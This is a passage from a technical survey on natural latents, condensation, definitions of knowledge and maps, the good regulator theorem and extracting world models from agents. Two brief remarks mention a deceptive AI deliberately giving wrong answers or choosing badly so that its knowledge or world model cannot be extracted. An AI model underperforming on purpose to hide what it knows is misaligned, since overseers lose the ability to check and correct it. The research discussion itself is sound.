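The example has a mediator and a redundant variable, but neither is a natural latent. The median leaves the batches correlated, since batches from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time nearly always have the same median as batches from one that lands heads 90% of the time. The exact bias is not redundant, because no finite batch reveals it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it more redundant, but coarser rounding leaves more correlation unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell list the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two batches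 of 500 rolls, but they don't calculate the errors for that example.

### A different question from 2019

Wentworth's 2019 post asked which processes make maps accurate, whereas the theorem relates one map to another. *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, however they arrived at them, and those predictions could be wrong. For example, two readers who are both misled by the clever arguer can still have concepts that translate perfectly.

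Wentworth and Lorell come closest to map-making when they discuss why different minds might converge on the same concepts. A system that must predict one part of the world from another, with limited capacity at some step, has a reason to use the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail has a reason to track whatever is redundant. If a natural latent exists, both pressures favour it. They expect this but do not prove it.

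They also suggest that a physicist who wants a concept to outlast the current theory can check whether it is a natural latent over some pair of observations. If the current theory predicts those observations correctly, and a later theory's latents fully explain how the observations are related, the later theory must contain the concept in some form.

### When the conditions fail

Natural latents often do not exist. An exact one requires a deterministic constraint between the observables, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), that accounts for everything they share. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coins that match 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the only functions that always agree are constants, and a constant doesn't explain the 0.53 bits that the coins share. Using X₁ itself as the latent removes the mediation error but leaves a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, nearly as large as the information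 they share. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases in practice to be approximate, so the size of the errors matters.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Three researchers had made a similar point in 2023, in a long critique of Wentworth's earlier theorems, where the abstractions also depended on the choice of variables. For example, the rolls of two dice share no information. But if someone records them as a sum and a difference, those two numbers are always both odd or both even, so their parity is a redundant variable that the original rolls did not have.

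Wentworth replied that the local causal structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions over others. He argued that nobody has a good reason to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and that changing variables within a patch does no harm. One of the critics objected that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is reasonable even though it mixes all the particles, and that many small local changes of variables can add up to a global one. Wentworth's reply is plausible for rocks and gases, but he had no theorem that picks out the right division, so for now it remains an assumption.

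Wentworth conceded several other criticisms. One was that his theorems applied to infinite limits, although people use abstractions in finite situations. He later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. Another researcher, who had also hoped for such a theory, complained that same year that one of the central results required infinitely many variables, so it could not explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. *Natural Latents* largely answers this objection, because its error bounds hold for two observables of finite size.

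The critics' complaint about the lack of evidence is still reasonable. It worried them that years of work had produced no major experiment on what Wentworth himself regarded as mostly an empirical claim. He mentioned some fairly simple checks on small image-recognition networks and said much of his other evidence was hard to show to outsiders. *Natural Latents* adds the coin calculation and some informal examples, but no measurement of an everyday concept such as "tree". A commenter on *The Plan* also doubted that the approach would work for concepts such as love and humour, which may seem natural only to minds built like human ones.

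### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, has a similar aim but allows many latents, each shared by a different group of observables. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to keep the pile small. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so one notebook of equations with both tags is better than two copies. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and the size of the pile is the sum of their entropies, each conditional on the more widely shared notebooks. The pile cannot be smaller than the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect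 condensations of the same variables must approximately correspond. In March 2026, other researchers showed that the agreement between exact natural latents is a special case of this result. But condensation has similar weaknesses. Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately, the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and, as *Condensation and relevance* (2026) explains, it too assumes at the start that the agents share a few variables. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) asks for less artificial examples than his own, in which each observation is the sum of the rolls of several biased dice.

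### What Wentworth and Lorell still want to explain

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on these problems. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold and says that he and Lorell have mostly moved on to looking for the next one.

One gap is that a natural latent fixes which information to keep but not how to represent it. Any reversible recoding is equally natural, but some are much easier to use than others. Wentworth notes that technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to charts of software dependencies, nearly all consist of boxes joined by lines, and he asks whether there is a general reason. A commenter suggested that the reason is that people can't follow many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain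 why methanol freezes at −98 °C instead of −96 °C, since it would need too many arrows. If the commenter is right, the familiar diagrams reflect which problems people choose to draw as well as the structure of the world.

The theory also does not supply high-level laws. It might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables that matter in a gas, but not the equation that connects them. It also gives no efficient way to generate a realistic example of the details from a summary. Knowing the temperature of a gas is not enough to generate a plausible small region of molecules, because one first needs a plausible boundary for the region, and Wentworth and Lorell do not know how to generate that either.

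They understand even less about how structure in the world gets into a trained neural network. They would like to find general laws for how networks store patterns, without knowing the patterns beforehand, and then use those laws to read natural abstractions out of networks trained on images or video. They expect to need singular learning theory (a branch of statistics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible settings) or something like it.

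A commenter objected that the basic version of that theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting, while real training improves a network by small local steps. By the commenter's rough estimate, the time local training needs to find a solution grows exponentially with the number of parts that must all be in place before any of them is useful. That number might be 1,000 for a solution that has to be learned all at once, but at most 50 if the network can learn the same solution in useful pieces. The concepts a network learns would then depend both on the data and on whether training can reach them in small steps.

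## Other attempts to say when a system contains a map

Wentworth and Lorell hope to read natural abstractions out of neural networks, which requires knowing what counts as a map inside a physical object. Researchers have approached this question from quite different starting points. Some have also asked whether a system must contain a map to perform well. That is a separate question, because a system can contain a good map without using it, and some systems do their job without one.

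### Recognising a map

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* and the posts that followed it, Flint (2021) looked for a physical measurement that could test whether knowledge is accumulating in a given region of a closed physical system. Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

He first considered defining knowledge by resemblance, so that a region gains knowledge if it comes to look more like its territory. A paper chart on a sailing ship passes this test as its lines come to match the coast, but a computer file of the same chart fails because the memory chip that stores it looks nothing like a coastline.

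Mutual information doesn't depend on how a chart is encoded, so the file counts as containing a map under this criterion, but so does nearly everything else. For example, light reflected off the Earth hits a rock in orbit and alters some of its electrons, so the rock's exact state carries a lot of information about events on the ground.

To exclude the rock, Flint counted only information in a digital layer, which groups physical states into coarser ones whose changes are predictable without the physical details. The zeros and ones of a computer are an example. But a video camera has a digital layer too, and one that records all day collects far more information than a person watching the same scene, although the person is much better at building models and acting on them.

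His last definition was that something gains knowledge when its actions become more finely tuned to its particular environment. The counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew has charted a coast but before anyone uses the chart. No one's actions changed, so by this definition the crew learned nothing.

One could reply that the crew would have used the chart if the ship had survived. Flint anticipated this and asked readers to imagine a ship heading into a storm that is certain to destroy it. This doesn't fully answer the reply, because a causal model can give the effects of an intervention that never happens, such as removing the storm. It is harder to decide which interventions to allow. If one may also add a reader who can decode the electrons in a rock, the rock counts as a map again.

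A commenter defended mutual information by accepting all the counterexamples as knowledge, as long as the level of abstraction is fixed first. An electron-by-electron description of the rock contains information about human affairs, but a description of its chemistry and larger cracks does not. Another reader noticed that moving the rock by a few atoms would change what it records, whereas a ship moved by a few atoms would produce the same chart. Both suggestions fit Wentworth's idea that abstractions are the information that survives noise and distance.

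Flint replied with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. If it had unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, he might switch it off. He would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos held all the data needed to work out the psychology. So he wanted to define what makes information ready for use. Specifying a level of abstraction doesn't provide that definition, because the videos and the understanding could both be files in the same digital memory.

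The difference seems to be how much computation it takes to get an answer from the stored data. The first commenter later gave the extreme case of a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes, which are codes that depend on the data but can't feasibly be reversed. Another reader proposed measuring how much a map shortens the shortest program that outputs the fact in question, but soon withdrew the idea because a short program can take impossibly long to run. Mutual information also ignores running time.

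Flint also wanted to find a system's knowledge by looking inside it, since a deceptive AI could give wrong answers, or lose bets, on purpose. He ended the sequence without a definition of knowledge. He still thought that knowledge was a real physical phenomenon, but that correspondences between maps and territories were far too common to explain it.

### Reading states as beliefs

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) look at how a system's internal state changes from one input to the next, whereas Wentworth's test for Naive Bayes examined the result of a single calculation.

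They define a machine as a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. To interpret the machine, an observer supplies two more things. One is a model φ(s|h), the probability of input s if some hidden variable has the value h. The other is an interpretation map ψ(h|y), which assigns to each state y a probability for each h. In the simplest case, where the hidden variable never changes, the interpretation is consistent if the following holds whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′:

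ψ(h|y) φ(s|h) = ψ(s|y) ψ(h|y′)

Here ψ(s|y) is the probability of input s according to the beliefs assigned to y. The equation is Bayes' rule, where the prior is the beliefs assigned to the old state and the posterior is those assigned to the new state.

One of their examples is a counter that receives a stream of +1s and −1s and stores only the running total k. An observer can interpret it as judging between two hypotheses, that +1 comes up 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Each +1 is three times as likely under the first hypothesis, and each −1 is three times as likely under the second. So if the odds start even, a total of k should make them 3ᵏ to 1 in favor of the first. After five +1s and three −1s, the total is 2 and the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the full list of eight inputs, so the interpretation is consistent.

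The same counter has other consistent interpretations. If the hypotheses are 60% and 40%, the odds are 1.5ᵏ to 1, and a total of 2 means a probability of only 69%. Nothing in the counter favours one interpretation over another. Virgo and colleagues accept this and suggest the choice might depend on facts outside the machine, such as what its designer intended.

The beliefs can also be consistent but wrong, because the definition doesn't depend on the real environment. If someone feeds the counter +1 and −1 in strict alternation, neither hypothesis is true, but the interpretation still holds. The definition therefore separates having a map from having an accurate one, and leaves out the causal link to the territory that Wentworth required.

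The definition is also fragile, because consistency in a finite machine depends on which transitions are possible, however improbable. If every input could take the machine from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations would give every state the same beliefs. Real memory chips may well be like this, since stray radiation can flip their bits. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate reasoning, which would presumably help, but they do not give any.

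### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that good performance requires a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the 1970 paper had more than 1,700 citations by late 2024 and that people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system's state S and a regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. Regulation succeeds if the entropy H(Z) is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

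The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. If in that state it always brought about whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would become more uneven and their entropy would fall. An optimal regulator already keeps entropy as low as possible, so each state must lead to a single outcome. If several actions produce that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one, leaving a function from states to actions. Conant and Ashby call this function a model. They conclude that a brain, as far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

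That is a very weak sense of "model". If a valve on a pipe with varying water pressure is always closed, the flow is always zero, so H(Z) is zero and the valve is an optimal regulator. Its action is a constant function of the pressure, so it contains no information about the pressure.

Wentworth made a similar complaint in his 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, where he said the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. He also pointed out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that copies its input to its output would count as a model.

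He first considered a regulator that receives only some data X about the system and maximises expected utility. Its simplest optimal action depends on X only through P[S|X], the probabilities of the system's states given the data. The regulator therefore acts as if it had calculated those probabilities, but it could be a table that lists an action for every input.

To force a model to exist inside the regulator, Wentworth gave it a memory. The data X arrive first, and the regulator stores a summary M. Later it receives further data Y, which determine what decision it faces, and it must act on M and Y alone. He then added four conditions:

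- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It needs information from X when it finally acts, after Y has arrived.
- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as possible.
- For any two different sets of probabilities P[S|X], there is some Y for which the best actions differ.

Under these conditions M must be P[S|X] or a recoding of it, as in the minimal map theorem. Suppose a morning forecast puts the chance of rain at either 30% or 40%, and in the afternoon someone offers the regulator a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If the ticket can have any price, the regulator must remember which forecast it saw, because a 35-cent ticket is worth buying only after the 40% forecast. If the price is always 50 cents, the regulator should refuse either way and can forget the forecast.

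The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the last condition, which plays the same role as a class of queries. Few real systems face such a wide range of decisions, let alone make all of them optimally. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends Conant and Ashby's result to outcomes that are partly random.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead keep the claim that every good regulator has a model and change what "having a model" means. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of joint agent and environment states that all meet the goal, and the agent and environment never leave this set once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set.

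Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22, in a room that warms or cools by one degree a minute. At each minute mark, the room is at 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees if the heater is on, and at 19, 20, 21 or 22 if it is off. An observer can read "on" as the thermostat's belief that the temperature is between 18 and 21. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined in this way always update consistently, although the agent may forget some of what it could have inferred.

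Their theorem covers every good regulator because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer assigns to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since its state narrows five possible temperatures to four. A map differs from a doorstop in how much the beliefs depend on the agent's state, and Virgo and colleagues leave that question for later work.

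### General agents

People use the term "world model" for systems ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still calls its meaning ambiguous. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it precisely, as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

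They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees all of them and can get from any one to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Somebody can give it any goal that consists of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ for every transition, with an error of at most

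|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has probability 0.5 and an agent pursues every 51-step goal perfectly, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.14. Long enough goals make the estimate as accurate as one likes for any δ below 1. Rare events are harder. If the true probability is 0.01, the bound for an agent that is perfect at 51-step goals is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

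To extract the model, one gives the agent either-or goals and watches its first action. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a certain door opens it. We ask a robot to push the door ten times and aim for either at most r openings or more than r. The robot must commit to one of these goals with its first action. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" until r reaches 7 and then switches, which gives an estimate of 7 in 10. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact.

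The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. If a push opens the door more often than a pull, it pushes, whether the figures are 70% and 20% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent always chooses perfectly, its choices put no limits on what any single transition probability could be.

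They also tested the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues show that an agent contains a model in the sense that someone can calculate the model from the agent's choices. They don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. One could in principle calculate human history from Flint's rock, too, but the agent is a better candidate for having a map because one fixed procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions, and it relies only on choices the agent already makes well. The information is therefore close to ready for use. But the procedure doesn't give Flint what he wanted for deceptive systems, because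 an agent that chose badly on purpose would give a false model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, an agent could choose its first action by coin toss every time and reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for agents that don't randomise. For the door, the robot chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If it prefers three openings in a row to one failure, then P³ > 1 − P, so P is above 0.68. If it prefers one failure to four openings in a row, P is below 0.72. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original bound.

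The theorem holds even when the agent can't see the whole state of the environment. This is surprising because all the states might look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. The best strategy after the first action is to move at random, which works only because there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

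An agent of that kind needs only a model of its own observations, and in 2025 a group of researchers studied how small such a model can be. They found that merging states that behave identically doesn't always produce the smallest model, and that shrinking it further can require negative "probabilities" for states that nobody could observe. But if the agent must be able to work out the model's state from its past actions and observations, there is a single smallest model. All optimal predictors with the same senses and actions share this model once everything irrelevant to prediction is removed.
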